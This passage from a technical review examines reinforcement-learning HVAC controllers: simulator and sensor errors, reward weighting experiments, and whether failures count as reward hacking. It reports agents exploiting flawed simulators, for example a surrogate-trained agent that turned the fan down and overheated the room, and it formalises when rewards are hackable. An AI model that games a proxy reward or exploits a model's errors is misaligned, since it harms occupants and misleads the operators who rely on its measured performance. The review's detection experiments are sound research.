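Small random errors may do little harm. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 zones for 30 days. A simple rule, with no learning, increased ventilation whenever measured carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. An "oracle" applied the same rule to the true level. With normal sensor drift, the two controllers made different decisions 2.6% of the time. With eight times as much drift, they differed 7% of the time, but energy use rose by only about 0.3% and air quality hardly changed.

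The errors had little effect because they went both ways, so unnecessary ventilation roughly balanced missed ventilation. A constant bias would not cancel out, and Saad Saoud names it as an important next test. The result is reassuring about noisy sensors, but it provides little evidence about learned controllers because a fixed rule can't learn which errors save energy.

In the same simulation, applying a median filter to a sensor's last three readings raised the share of different decisions from 2.6% to 6.3%, because the filter reacted late. Taking the median across several sensors avoids this delay but requires buying more sensors.

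An attacker could also falsify sensor readings. *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (2022) simulated two such attacks in a large room in Orlando on a July day. One made the room sensor read 1 °C too high for 12 hours, and the other froze its reading slightly above the setpoint, so the room never appeared to reach its target. Both attacks increased energy use. The description of these tests mentions no learned controller, so they don't show whether an agent would exploit a false reading.

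### A battery that missed its setpoints

Simulators can be wrong about equipment as well as temperatures. Prakash and colleagues trained an agent in simulation to control the air supply and a battery for a one-zone building at FLEXLAB, the Berkeley test facility. Electricity cost $0.13 per kWh normally and $1.33 from 4 to 9 pm, so the agent could save money by charging the battery at the low price and using it in the evening. In the simulation, the equipment always did what the agent requested.

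The real battery did not always charge or discharge at the requested rate. Prakash and colleagues measured the effect by running the same agent with the real battery and with a simulated one that followed every request exactly. Over 24 hours, energy cost more than twice as much with the real battery. Every kilowatt-hour that a battery fails to deliver in the evening has to come from the grid at ten times the normal price.

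The ideal battery model misled the agent here too. Charging when electricity is cheap and discharging in the evening makes sense with either battery, so nothing suggests that training steered the agent towards a fault in the model. The doubling also overstates the harm from poor training, because no controller could make the real battery perform like the ideal one. A fairer comparison would have used a second agent trained with a realistic battery model. Lost commands cause a similar problem, as in the Indiana trial in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*.

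In another test, Prakash and colleagues trained two agents on data that differed only in the power drawn by the supply fan, typically about 8.5% of the building's load. One dataset came from a calibrated model and the other from an uncalibrated one. Both agents then ran in shadow mode, without controlling the building. Their supply-air temperature setpoints differed by 3.9 °C on average, and their battery rates by 189 W.

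The paper concludes that poor training data had the largest effect of the assumptions it tested, but its own results make this doubtful. Two agents trained with the same configuration but different random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices in training) chose actions that differed by 4.3 °C and 163 W. The fan data may have mattered, but changing the seed alone changed the actions by about as much. Separating the two effects would require training several agents on each dataset.

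### When a rough simulator is good enough

A newer field test found that agents can tolerate large simulator errors in a simpler task. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, describes agents that Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard trained on four models of the same test house. The models had different insulation and air leakage, so their rates of heat loss differed by roughly 30%. All four agents kept the real house within 1 °C of the setpoint, although they had learned different strategies.

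Feedback probably explains this. If the house loses heat faster than the model predicted, the agent detects the drop in room temperature and heats more. A battery plan has less chance to recover, because the expensive hours have begun by the time the agent detects that the battery is underperforming. Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory cautions that accuracy may matter more when the task is to shift energy use in response to prices or the grid's needs.

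Even simple temperature control fails if the model leaves out something essential. *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an undated conference abstract by Kerr and Howard, describes agents trained on four heat-balance models of a commercial building and tested on a detailed simulation. The most complete model treated the outside walls, roof, floor and inside walls separately. Its agent followed the occupancy schedule, but within a wider temperature range than intended. Agents trained on the simpler models kept the building consistently too warm or too cold, because those models represented its stored heat poorly. Leaving out the mass of the floor apparently does more harm than a 30% error in insulation.

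### An agent that turned the fan down

The clearest case of an HVAC agent using a simulator's error comes from *Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, by Guo, Fu and colleagues at Texas A&M (a different Guo led the Berkeley group). The Texas A&M team used a detailed simulation in place of a real one-room building in Chicago, fitted simpler models, called surrogates, to its data, and trained agents on the surrogates. Each agent chose the speed of a fan that blew cold air into the room, and its reward penalised energy cost, temperature deviations and abrupt changes in fan speed.

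One surrogate model used decision trees to predict the room temperature, with a typical error of only 0.94 °C on a test day. But at low fan speeds, it tended to predict temperatures much lower than the room would really have reached. The agent learned to turn the fan down because the surrogate predicted that this would keep the room comfortable while using little energy. In the virtual building, the room became very hot.

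This fits the definition of exploitation because, in the surrogate, a slow fan saved energy without reducing comfort, so training favoured it. The small average error did not reveal the flaw because it combined fan speeds where the model was accurate with those where it was badly wrong. The surrogate's inputs may have contributed. They included outdoor temperature, sunshine, hour of the day and airflow, but no earlier room temperature, so the model could not track heat building up in the room.

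The team then collected three months of data instead of one, using the same kinds of fan test. The decision-tree model still had the smallest average error of the three surrogates, about 1.6 °C, but its largest error was over 14 °C. A simple heat-balance model had a larger average error, about 2.2 °C, but its error never exceeded 6 °C.

With the best of six random seeds, the agent trained on decision trees beat the rule-based controller's reward by 14%, and the agent trained on a heat-balance model beat it by 7%. But averaged over all seeds and all of training, the decision-tree agent scored −1,747 in the virtual building, compared with −754 for the heat-balance agent and −747 for the rule-based controller. The heat-balance model is the safer choice for a real building, where an engineer can't test six policies on the occupants and keep the best. Guo and colleagues at Texas A&M also found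 it the most robust.

An agent could have similarly exploited the hotel simulator, in which energy use fell for many units as the cooling valve opened wider. It could have learned to open valves to lower the simulated energy use, but no agent trained on the faulty version controlled the hotel. Ali and colleagues corrected the simulator so that opening a valve could not reduce energy use, and later replaced it with the building's records.

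Training on recorded data avoids simulator errors, but the data can have quirks of its own. In *Autonomous Building Control Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Schepers, Eyckerman and colleagues trained an agent on 24 days of data from a room at the University of Antwerp. In several runs, the agent's actions strongly followed the minutes of the hour, for no obvious physical reason. The data came from the Covid-19 pandemic and sometimes showed a 10 °C setpoint in an occupied room, probably because people had opened the windows for ventilation. These patterns could mislead an agent, but the paper doesn't show that any agent gained reward from them.

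Researchers have warned about exploitation more often than they have documented it. Schepers and colleagues note that an agent could do well in a simulator by exploiting a flaw and then fail in the real building. *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (2023), on Google's building simulator, warns that agents are prone to learning false patterns. Neither gives an example of exploitation in a building. The problem is familiar outside HVAC. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* treats it as an early warning about reinforcement learning in general, and its author's own example is on DeepMind's list of specification gaming.

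The small number of reported cases is weak evidence that exploitation is rare in buildings. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control tested a controller in a real building. Agents that run only in a simulator can exploit its errors without anyone noticing, because their performance is measured in the same simulator.

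### A second sensor that the agent can't see

Researchers could find more cases by installing a freshly calibrated reference sensor beside each sensor that defines an important limit, and keeping the reference readings out of the agent's inputs, reward and training data. They would then run the agent and the old controller on alternate days, as in BCOOLER's trials, so that slow drift affects both about equally. They would compare the gap between the reference and ordinary sensors under each controller.

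| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same gap under both controllers, and the reference stays within the limit | The sensor error is harmless so far |
| Same gap, but the reference exceeds the limit mainly on the agent's days | The agent runs closer to the limit, and the sensor error hides the breach |
| Larger gap on the agent's days | The agent's actions increase the sensor error |
| Gap changes suddenly and stays changed under both controllers | Somebody recalibrated a sensor, or one has failed |

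The third result would be the strongest sign of exploitation. For the thermostat under the air outlet, the reference sensor would sit at a desk. If the desk were 0.3 °C warmer than the thermostat on days when the old controller ran and 1.5 °C warmer on days when the agent ran, the researchers could retrain the agent with the desk sensor's reading in its reward. If the bursts of cold air then stopped, the agent had probably been exploiting the thermostat.

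Researchers can test riskier errors in simulation. They could adapt Saad Saoud's oracle design by replacing the fixed rule with a learned agent and the random drift with a constant bias. They could also give the agent two similar cooling circuits and make the limit sensor on one read 2 °F low. If the agent moved more of the cooling to that circuit than it did with accurate sensors, it would be exploiting the error.

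Engineers can likewise check a simulator against a second simulator of a different kind. If a policy scores well on a decision-tree model but badly on a heat-balance model of the same building, at least one of the models is wrong, and the engineer can examine the actions for which their predictions differ. Sweeping the fan from 0 to 100% is an even simpler check. At Texas A&M, this exposed errors of up to 16 °C in the decision-tree model without an agent or an occupied building.

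## Penalties, constraints and occupant feedback compared in experiments

Any controller can reduce comfort violations by using more energy. To show that a new reward or constraint is better than the old one, researchers have to choose the old one's penalty with equal care and compare the two at equal energy use. Few experiments do both. All the experiments compared here took place in simulation, where different controllers can run the same building in the same weather.

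### Eight houses in Morocco

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* simulates a year in eight small houses in Ben Guerir, Morocco, treating each as one zone. Two agents learned from the same reward formula, a weighted sum of power and degrees outside a 20 to 26 °C band, but used different training algorithms. One used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The other used soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages the agent to keep trying varied actions.

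| Controller | Energy per year | Time with any zone outside the band | Degree-hours outside, median zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 8,330 kWh | 46.6% | Not given |
| PPO | 8,126 kWh | 15.4% | 615 |
| SAC | 6,034 kWh | 37.8% | 4,513 |
| PPO, retrained with 99% of the weight on comfort | Not given | 0% | 0 |

The first two agents both beat the rule-based controller on energy and comfort. But during occupied hours, that controller acted only when the temperature was more than half a degree outside the band, so it was bound to breach the band often. A rule that reacted just inside the band would probably have avoided many of these violations for little extra energy. The researchers expect smaller gains over well-tuned MPC or conventional control.

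The study's two main results, 67% fewer violations and 27.6% less energy, come from different agents. SAC used 2,092 kWh less than PPO, worth about €630 at the €0.30 per kWh of the earlier example room. Going by the median zone, it also added roughly 31,000 degree-hours of discomfort across the eight houses. SAC's policy is therefore better only if a degree-hour of discomfort costs less than about €0.02. If both agents trained with the same weights, at least one of them almost certainly did not find the best policy. Researchers who changed the reward and the algorithm together could easily mistake this kind of difference for an effect of the reward.

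The "safe" policy is the retrained one, which stayed inside the band for the whole simulated year. It was trained with a heavy comfort penalty and no constraint, so the result is a success for the penalty. Without an energy figure, it is unclear whether the policy kept to the band by using more energy. The safety proof requires the recorded temperatures to stay about 1 °C inside the band, between 21 and 25 °C, but the paper reports only that they stayed between 20 and 26 °C.

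### Physics violations and comfort violations

Hedayat, Ziarati and Manganelli (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Framework for HVAC Optimization*, built limits into training in a simulated five-zone office of about 900 m². When the agent's neural network proposes a command, an extra layer keeps it within the equipment's range and limits how fast it can change. The supply air temperature, for example, can change by at most 1 °C every five minutes. Training also penalises actions that would lead to physically impossible states. Physics violations fell from 847 to 12 per 10,000 steps.

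A physics violation is a command that changes too fast for the equipment, or a simulated state in which relative humidity exceeds 100% or the energy flows don't balance. Occupants would not feel one, and the impossible states cannot occur in a real room. Hedayat and colleagues count comfort violations separately, as occupied hours with a predicted mean vote (PMV) outside ±0.5. The full agent had 62 such hours a year, 79% fewer than the 298 of an ordinary unconstrained agent.

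Even for physics violations, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The figure of 847 comes from a version of the new agent without its physics layer. In a second count, which combines comfort and equipment limits, the ordinary agent had about 950 violations a year (about 90 per 10,000 steps) and the full agent about 145 (about 14 per 10,000 steps), a reduction of 85%. The two counts are roughly the same for the full agent but differ by a factor of nine for the unconstrained agents.

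The energy results are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, the full agent used 122 kWh per square metre a year and the ordinary agent used 152. But in a test of different strengths for the physics penalty, the full agent used 151 at the standard setting, which would leave almost no saving. In a third comparison, the full agent used 4% less energy and had 35% fewer degree-hours outside the comfort band. All three results favour the full agent, so it probably reduced violations without using more energy, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

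The limits may not explain all of the full agent's advantage over the ordinary agent. Hedayat and colleagues were unusually careful in training each agent with 50 random seeds and giving the controllers equal tuning budgets, but the full agent also had an extra comfort penalty that the ordinary agent lacked. The full agent used 34.7% less energy than the rule-based controller. Removing the physics layer reduced this saving to 28.3%, while the ordinary agent saved 18.6%. More than half of the gap between the full and ordinary agents therefore came from changes other than the physics layer.

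### Drawing the trade-off curve

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Optimization for HVAC Systems in Multi-VAV Open Offices*, provide enough data to draw a rough curve of energy against violations. They simulated a 930 m² open-plan office in Greenville, South Carolina. A deep Q-network switched each of the office's six zones between a narrow temperature range, about 22 to 23 °C, and a very wide one. They tried ten combinations of weights on energy and temperature, and the table shows the five that no other combination beat on both measures.

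| Energy weight : temperature weight | Energy saved compared with the existing schedule | Comfort violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 41.7% | 3.54% |
| 2 : 2 | 39.3% | 1.72% |
| 5 : 5 | 36.6% | 1.01% |
| 10 : 10 | 35.6% | 0.94% |
| 1 : 10 | 30.4% | 0.86% |

These points form a trade-off curve when energy use is plotted against violations. At the loose end, cutting violations from 3.54% to 1.72% reduces the energy saving by 2.4 percentage points, while at the strict end a much smaller cut, from 0.94% to 0.86%, reduces it by 5.2 points.

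A new reward or constraint is an improvement if it leads to fewer violations than the curve shows at the same energy use. If its result lies on the curve, the engineer could have got the same result by changing a weight.

Comparing methods at only one setting each can be misleading. The 5 : 5 setting saved 36.6% with 1.01% violations, while the 1 : 5 setting of the same reward saved 35.1% with 1.18%. If the researchers had tried only the 1 : 5 setting, a new method that matched the 5 : 5 results would have looked better on both measures, even though changing the setting of the existing reward would have achieved the same improvement.

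Settings with the same ratio of energy weight to temperature weight, such as 2:2 and 10:10, give different results partly because the reward also penalises humidity and switching. If the weights on those terms stay fixed, raising both main weights makes humidity and switching matter less. Some of the variation is probably chance, since increasing the energy weight from 1 to 10 with the temperature weight at 1 lowered the energy saving from 41.1% to 40.4%. Differences of about one percentage point are too small to rank methods without repeated training runs.

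A curve of savings against comfort violations can also omit how often the controller changes its control signals. In a separate comparison, the strictest version of the controller saved 37.5% with only 0.64% violations, better than any point in the table at that level of comfort. However, it changed its control signals about 36,000 times in the test, compared with about 6,000 for a version that allowed 1.29% violations. An owner would want to know how the extra changes affect the equipment before calling the result an improvement.

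The comparison of graded and binary rewards comes from the same office. The graded reward penalised the squared distance from the comfort range, while the binary one applied a fixed penalty whenever a zone was outside it. Training levelled off after five simulated years with the graded reward, but took 20 years to reach the same level with the binary reward and still fluctuated after 40. This fits the weakness of step penalties described earlier, but the result covers only learning speed. Placing the binary reward on the curve would require energy and violation figures for a fully trained agent, which are missing.

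### Changing the weight in Sinergym

Manjavacas and colleagues used the Sinergym software to test comfort weights from 25 to 100% in a five-zone office and a data centre, each in three climates. Raising the weight from 25 to 50% reduced violations the most. Further increases helped less, and in the hot-climate office, weights of 95, 97 and 99% gave nearly the same comfort. In the cool-climate office, more weight on comfort reduced violations with hardly any increase in power, so the agent with the lower weight had not reached the best available trade-off. Each result comes from one random seed, so luck in training may explain some of these patterns.

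With equal weights on energy and comfort, none of the three learning algorithms earned a higher reward than the office's fixed seasonal rule. In the New York climate, SAC used 7% less power than the rule, but conditions were outside the comfort range 33% of the time instead of 28%. SAC may simply have traded comfort for energy savings, without controlling the building any better. Another algorithm, TD3, did worse than the rule on both measures in all three climates.

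Much of the problem seems to have come from one season. TD3 was outside the comfort range for 33.4% of the New York year, which matches the share of days from June to September. The range was 23 to 26 °C in those months and 20 to 23.5 °C in the others. The agents could not set the heating above 22.5 °C, so on cool summer days they could not heat the office into the range, whatever the reward weights. The rule also fit the comfort range poorly. It could heat to 26 °C, but in summer it started cooling only at 29 °C, three degrees above the range.

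The data centre gives a clearer result. In the hot climate, TD3 used 6% less power than the rule and earned a better reward. It exceeded the 27 °C limit 15% of the time, by at most 0.7 °C, while the rule almost never exceeded it. The reward favoured this trade because the energy saving outweighed the penalties for many tiny violations. A fair comparison would use the same rule with a slightly higher target temperature.

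### A weight that follows the weather

In *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) let the weight on comfort change with the outdoor temperature. They used two test cases from BOPTEST, an open-source collection of simulated buildings with standard test periods and scores. One was a Belgian house in the coldest part of January, and the other was a small office near Denver in October.

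In winter, the daytime weight on comfort is below 1% when it is 10 °C outside, 50% at 5 °C and above 99% at −2 °C. The agent with this varying weight used less energy in both buildings than one with a fixed weight of 50%. It also kept the house clearly more comfortable, while both agents kept the office comfortable.

A fixed weight of 50% is only one point on the trade-off curve between comfort and energy use. Another of the team's experiments in effect tested two more for the house, because moving the formula's temperature threshold kept the winter weight near 100% or near zero. With the weight near 100%, comfort was about the same as with the varying weight, but energy use was higher. With the weight near zero, the agent used less energy but caused more discomfort. The varying weight therefore did better than fixed weights of 50% and nearly 100%, which is encouraging, but a fixed weight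 of 80 or 90% might have matched it.

The weight also has less influence than its range suggests, because the energy part of the reward depends on comfort too. The energy part is positive when the room is inside the comfort band and negative when the room is outside it, so the agent loses reward for leaving the band even when the comfort part has no weight.

The summer formula keeps the weight on comfort near 100% on ordinary warm days but lowers it again in extreme heat. During occupied hours, the weight would be 50% at 40 °C outdoors and below 1% at 45 °C, so comfort would count for too little in the reward during a heatwave. Testing in a mild October could not expose this fault, but a wider range of test weather or a plot of the formula up to 45 °C would have.

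### Complaints compared with the predicted mean vote

Korkusuz trained one agent on a simulated person's thermostat complaints and another directly on that person's PMV, in the same room. After the first part of each day, the PMV-trained agent kept PMV within ±0.2, compared with ±0.6 for the complaint-trained agent. Making the person complain more readily did not improve control. The complaint-trained agent made 100 training passes over each batch of data instead of 10, so a lack of computation doesn't explain its worse result.

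This comparison could not have favoured complaints, because PMV determined how often the person complained, served as the other agent's reward and was then used to measure comfort for both agents. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy the agent lost by learning from noisy complaints instead of from an exact measure of comfort, which a real controller doesn't have.

Suppose the person preferred a PMV of +1, which is slightly warm by the usual standard. An agent that held PMV at 0 would always miss that ideal by one point. An agent that learned from complaints could do better, even if it again missed the ideal by 0.6. Korkusuz's experiments did not include such a person. They also had no energy term and used a single seed per condition, so they provide no trade-off curve for occupant feedback.

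### MPC under the same limits

MPC is a strong baseline for a learned controller. In the South Carolina office, one version of the learned controller saved 39.2% of energy with 1.29% violations, slightly better than MPC's 38.2% and 1.77%. Chance might produce differences of about this size, and the comparison included only one MPC setting. The learned controller had clearer advantages in computing time and in switching, with about 6,000 signal changes against MPC's 46,000.

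Hedayat and colleagues report a much larger gap in the five-zone office. MPC used 157 kWh per square metre a year and had 234 uncomfortable hours, compared with 122 kWh and 62 hours for the full learning agent. But MPC planned only one or two hours ahead (the paper gives both figures), which is short for a building that has to be warm before people arrive. The agent did not differ significantly from MPC with perfect forecasts in either energy or comfort.

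In the Belgian house, the agent with the weather-dependent weight performed about as well as an earlier study's MPC controller, which used a very simple model of the building. The idealised MPC controller for the Swiss office used far less energy than the learning agent. These results give little reason to expect a learned controller to beat a well-built MPC on comfort and energy. Its more likely advantage is that nobody has to build and maintain the planning model.

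### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would compare four learned controllers in one simulated building: one with a weighted reward, one with a constraint and a self-adjusting penalty, one with a filter that corrects unsafe actions, and one with a reward learned from occupants. It would also include MPC as a reference and a tuned rule-based baseline. The learned controllers would share the same training algorithm, sensors, equipment limits and number of tuning runs.

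Each learned method would need a full curve. The researchers could train each method at eight settings, such as different penalty weights or violation budgets, with ten random seeds per setting. For four methods, that makes 320 training runs. Wang, Chen and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to train one agent on a high-end desktop computer, so at that speed the experiment would take about nine days.

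The budgets must be achievable, or the constraint turns into a fixed penalty, as it did in Liebeskind and colleagues' simulated house. The researchers should count violations both before and after the filter corrects an action.

They would then test every controller in weather not included in its training, including a heatwave and a severe cold spell. The simulated occupants should have different ideal temperatures, hidden from all the controllers, and should sometimes stay silent when uncomfortable. Otherwise PMV would again be correct by definition. The main graph would show energy use against degree-hours away from the occupants' ideal temperatures, with the spread across seeds. Separate graphs would show the worst room, humidity and equipment switching.

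In theory, a constraint on average violations and a penalty set at the constraint's shadow price should lead to almost the same policy if both count violations in the same way and training succeeds. If their curves differed, one method would be easier to train. The filter and the occupant-based reward could do better than both because the filter also uses a model of the building and the occupant-based reward also uses people's votes.

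Finally, the researchers would set the best two methods to use equal energy in simulation, then alternate them in a real building for a year. They would meter the energy and ask randomly chosen occupants each week whether they were comfortable. If one method left fewer occupants uncomfortable at the same measured energy use, its advantage would hold outside the simulator.

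## Are these failures reward hacking or ordinary trade-offs?

Suppose a learned controller lets an office cool to 18 °C on winter afternoons, and the heating bill falls. An AI safety researcher may see this as reward hacking, in which an agent improves a proxy while doing worse on the real goal. The engineer who set the reward weights may see nothing wrong, because a low comfort weight trades warmth for money just as a low thermostat setting does.

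On the reward-hacking view, the cold office is a physical example of a general problem, which is that every reward leaves something out and an agent that optimises hard enough will exploit the omission. On the trade-off view, the designer chose the cold office, and most of the remaining trouble comes from agents that learned badly or learned from bad data. Manjavacas and colleagues describe higher comfort violation in their simulations as a trade, calling it "ultimately profitable for the agent".

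The remedy depends on which view is correct. More training should help an agent that has learned badly, but it could make a reward-hacking agent worse.

### The formal test

Skalse and colleagues offer a test that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Let W(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns under the written formula, and V(π) the total it would earn under a formula that captured everything the owner and occupants want. The written reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

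W(π′) > W(π) and V(π′) < V(π)

Switching from π to π′ then improves the score but makes the building worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, and that either always or never cleans a given room. If the written reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. In this example, leaving rooms out does not make the reward hackable if together they are worth no more than the least valuable room that is counted.

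That protection disappears once the robot can act at random. Under the reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans the attic one day in a hundred and does nothing else scores higher than one that cleans the kitchen every day. Over all stochastic policies, a reward is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem. But Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never reach the bad policy.

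### A low weight, a missing term and a faulty sensor

The example room from earlier saves €0.02 for every degree-hour below the comfort band. Let λ be the written penalty and v the occupants' actual loss, both per degree-hour. Letting the room cool by s degrees below the band changes W by (0.02 − λ)s per hour and V by (0.02 − v)s per hour. These changes have opposite signs only if €0.02 lies between λ and v.

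| Written penalty λ | Actual loss v | Effect of a colder room | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.01 | €0.05 | W rises, V falls | Hackable |
| €0.025 | €0.05 | Both fall | Wrong weight, but harmless here |
| €0.01 | €0.015 | Both rise | A trade worth making |

A weight can therefore be wrong by half without doing harm, but this one would make the reward hackable if a cold spell raised the cost of a degree-hour to €0.03.

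Whether a failure counts as reward hacking or a trade-off also depends on whose loss v represents. A landlord who works elsewhere might set v at €0.01, while a tenant who works in the room might set it at €0.50. The same cold room could then be a good trade-off by the landlord's value and reward hacking by the tenant's. The trade-off view is most convincing when the person who chose the weight also uses the room.

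A missing humidity term makes a reward hackable if some action saves energy by leaving the air damp. In the simulated Florida auditorium, leaving out humidity saved no energy, so the humidity-aware policy scored better on both the written objective and the true one. The two objectives can rank policies in opposite orders only if drying the air costs extra. Suppose a controller supplies warmer air so that the cooling coil removes less water. If this saves €1 a night and the owner would pay €3 to avoid the damp, the written objective W rises by €1 and the true objective V falls by €2.

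When a sensor may be faulty, the answer depends on whether it is accurate, which the controller can't observe. BCOOLER raised a chiller's setpoint to 47 °F. If the master sensor was accurate, W and V both rose. If it read low, W rose but V fell, assuming the warmer water did some harm.

Results from outside building control suggest that wrong weights are the least dangerous of these faults. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, only one of four misweighted rewards lowered the true objective, compared with four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered too small a domain. Nine rewards are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the view that poorly chosen comfort weights produce ordinary trade-offs, while sensor problems and missing terms lead to reward hacking.

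### Worse than the old controller

The definition in *Correlated Proxies* is more useful for classifying real controllers, because under it a policy is hacking only if it does worse than a base policy, such as the old rule-based controller. The written reward must also correlate with the true one in the situations the base policy produces, which excludes rewards that were never sensible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

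The correlation requirement may also explain why a designer would overlook humidity. An old controller that always cools the supply air to 12.8 °C keeps the rooms fairly dry, so humidity varies little in its records. Under that controller, a reward that omits humidity correlates well with what people want, but the correlation weakens when a new controller stops drying the air.

*Correlated Proxies* also proves a lower limit on how the true reward changes. With r as the correlation, and each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy,

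true gain ≥ (1/r) × [written gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the old one's. Suppose r is 0.9 and the written reward improves by one standard deviation. If the new controller spends all its time in conditions that made up half of the old controller's time, in the same proportions, χ² is 1 and the true reward rises by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If those conditions made up only a tenth of the old controller's time, χ² is 9 and the limit is −0.34, so the building could end up worse off.

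By this definition, most of the field trials with comfort records show no reward hacking, since energy use fell and comfort stayed about the same or improved. The Indiana house is harder to classify because it was somewhat cooler under the agent, and whether that counts as hacking depends on how much the household valued each degree of warmth.

### Two agents in the same pit

Two agents can behave identically for different reasons. On Jueng's teaching grid, one agent chose a pit with a reward of +5 because it was under-trained, and another chose a pit with a reward of +20 because doing so was optimal.

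The nearest pit is four steps from the start, and the goal is eight. Each step before the last costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. For a pit reward of R, the two routes are worth

Pit: −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × R = 0.857R − 0.285

Goal: −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 0.95⁷ × 10 = 6.38

Setting the two equal gives the threshold of 7.774. More training could therefore have corrected the agent at +5, but not at +20, where the pit is worth 16.9.

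Changing the discount factor can turn one case into the other. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.8 would reduce the threshold to about 3.8, and a pit reward of +5 would then make the pit the best choice. A building controller can have the same problem if its planning horizon is short enough to include the night's energy saving but not the cold morning.

In the example room, heating improves the reward only if the penalty is above the threshold of €0.02 per degree-hour. If the reward sets the penalty at €0.05 and the agent leaves the heating off, training has failed. If the penalty is €0.01, leaving the room just as cold is the best policy for that reward.

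### Why dramatic cases seem rare

Skalse and colleagues mention a racing game in which a boat circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Published HVAC field trials don't seem to contain anything so dramatic.

One reason is that HVAC agents have few ways to go wrong. Li and Zhang cut the comfort weight in the Mountain View simulator from 0.2 to 0.05, which left 95% of the weight on energy and carbon, and still found no comfort violations. Even the lowest permitted setpoints kept the rooms comfortable on the mild summer day they simulated. Those setpoints could also save only 14% of the old schedule's cost, because $35.44 of the remaining $35.51 paid for electrical equipment, such as fans and pumps, that the agent could not switch off. In a cold climate, where the boiler has to run to keep people comfortable, the same limits would offer less protection.

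Coarse controls may also limit reward hacking. When Pan and colleagues let an agent in a traffic simulation choose its acceleration more precisely, the reward it was trained on stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. The agent in the Berkeley test cell had coarse controls, with only four daytime actions.

Conditions in a building change slowly, which gives people time to intervene. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that temperature and carbon dioxide change slowly enough to leave several minutes between control actions. But small changes can add up in a slow system. *Correlated Proxies* tests this with an agent that controls a simulated diabetes patient's insulin under a reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Penalising doses unlike the base policy's did not solve the problem, because slightly smaller doses could still take blood glucose far outside the healthy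 range. Even at the best penalty setting, the true score was about −73,000, no better than the base policy's −72,600. Penalising unusual combinations of glucose level and dose raised it to about −48,000. For a building, this suggests that limiting how fast a setpoint can move offers less protection than limiting how cold the rooms can get.

Fallback controllers and watchful operators, like those at BCOOLER's plants, also prevent harm. But they make reward hacking harder to notice, because the only trace of an attempt may be a log entry showing that the old controller took over.

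Finally, some HVAC agents do only limited optimisation. BCOOLER compared actions only by their predicted effects over a short, fixed period. Luo and colleagues preferred this to discounting partly because facility managers found it easier to understand. An agent that chooses actions this way is unlikely to find an elaborate strategy whose benefits come much later.

Weak optimisation is the least reassuring of these explanations because it may stop applying as agents improve. In several of Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger neural networks earned more written reward but less true reward, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour.

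### How little the field record can rule out

Dramatic cases may also seem rare because researchers have run few trials, many of them short, and have rarely designed them to detect hacking. Khabbazi and colleagues counted 23 field tests of reinforcement learning in their 2025 review. If each test had an independent 12% chance of involving hacking, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in 23. If only half the tests could have detected hacking, a rate of about 23% would leave the same 5% chance of finding none.

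Even the best-known evidence is limited to BCOOLER's two trials. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that a learning controller ran it.

Researchers can also miss hacking because of where they measure energy. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, examine 80 field papers on commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the researchers controlled only part of a building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat drawn from neighbouring zones.

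Khabbazi and Kircher derive the size of the error. When every zone pays the same, slowly changing price for heat,

overestimate / true saving = heat flow to neighbouring zones per degree / heat flow outdoors per degree

If twice as much heat flows through the inside walls as through the outside walls, the reported saving is three times the true one. In a room with no outside wall, none of the reported saving is real.

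They also simulated a two-zone building in Indiana during a five-day cold snap, with a controller that minimised the heating cost of one zone. That zone's cost fell from $10.17 to $8.34, a saving of $1.83. The other zone's cost rose by $1.21, so the building saved only $0.62.

This becomes an example of reward hacking if discomfort is given a price, which Khabbazi and Kircher don't do. The controlled zone was mostly 1 to 2 °C cooler than before, which adds up to at most about 200 degree-hours. If its occupants valued a degree-hour at half a cent, their discomfort would cost about $1. The controller would then appear to gain $0.83, but the owner and occupants together would be $0.38 worse off than under the old controller. In a field trial that metered only the controlled zone, the controller would look successful.

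### Buildings in catalogues of reward hacking

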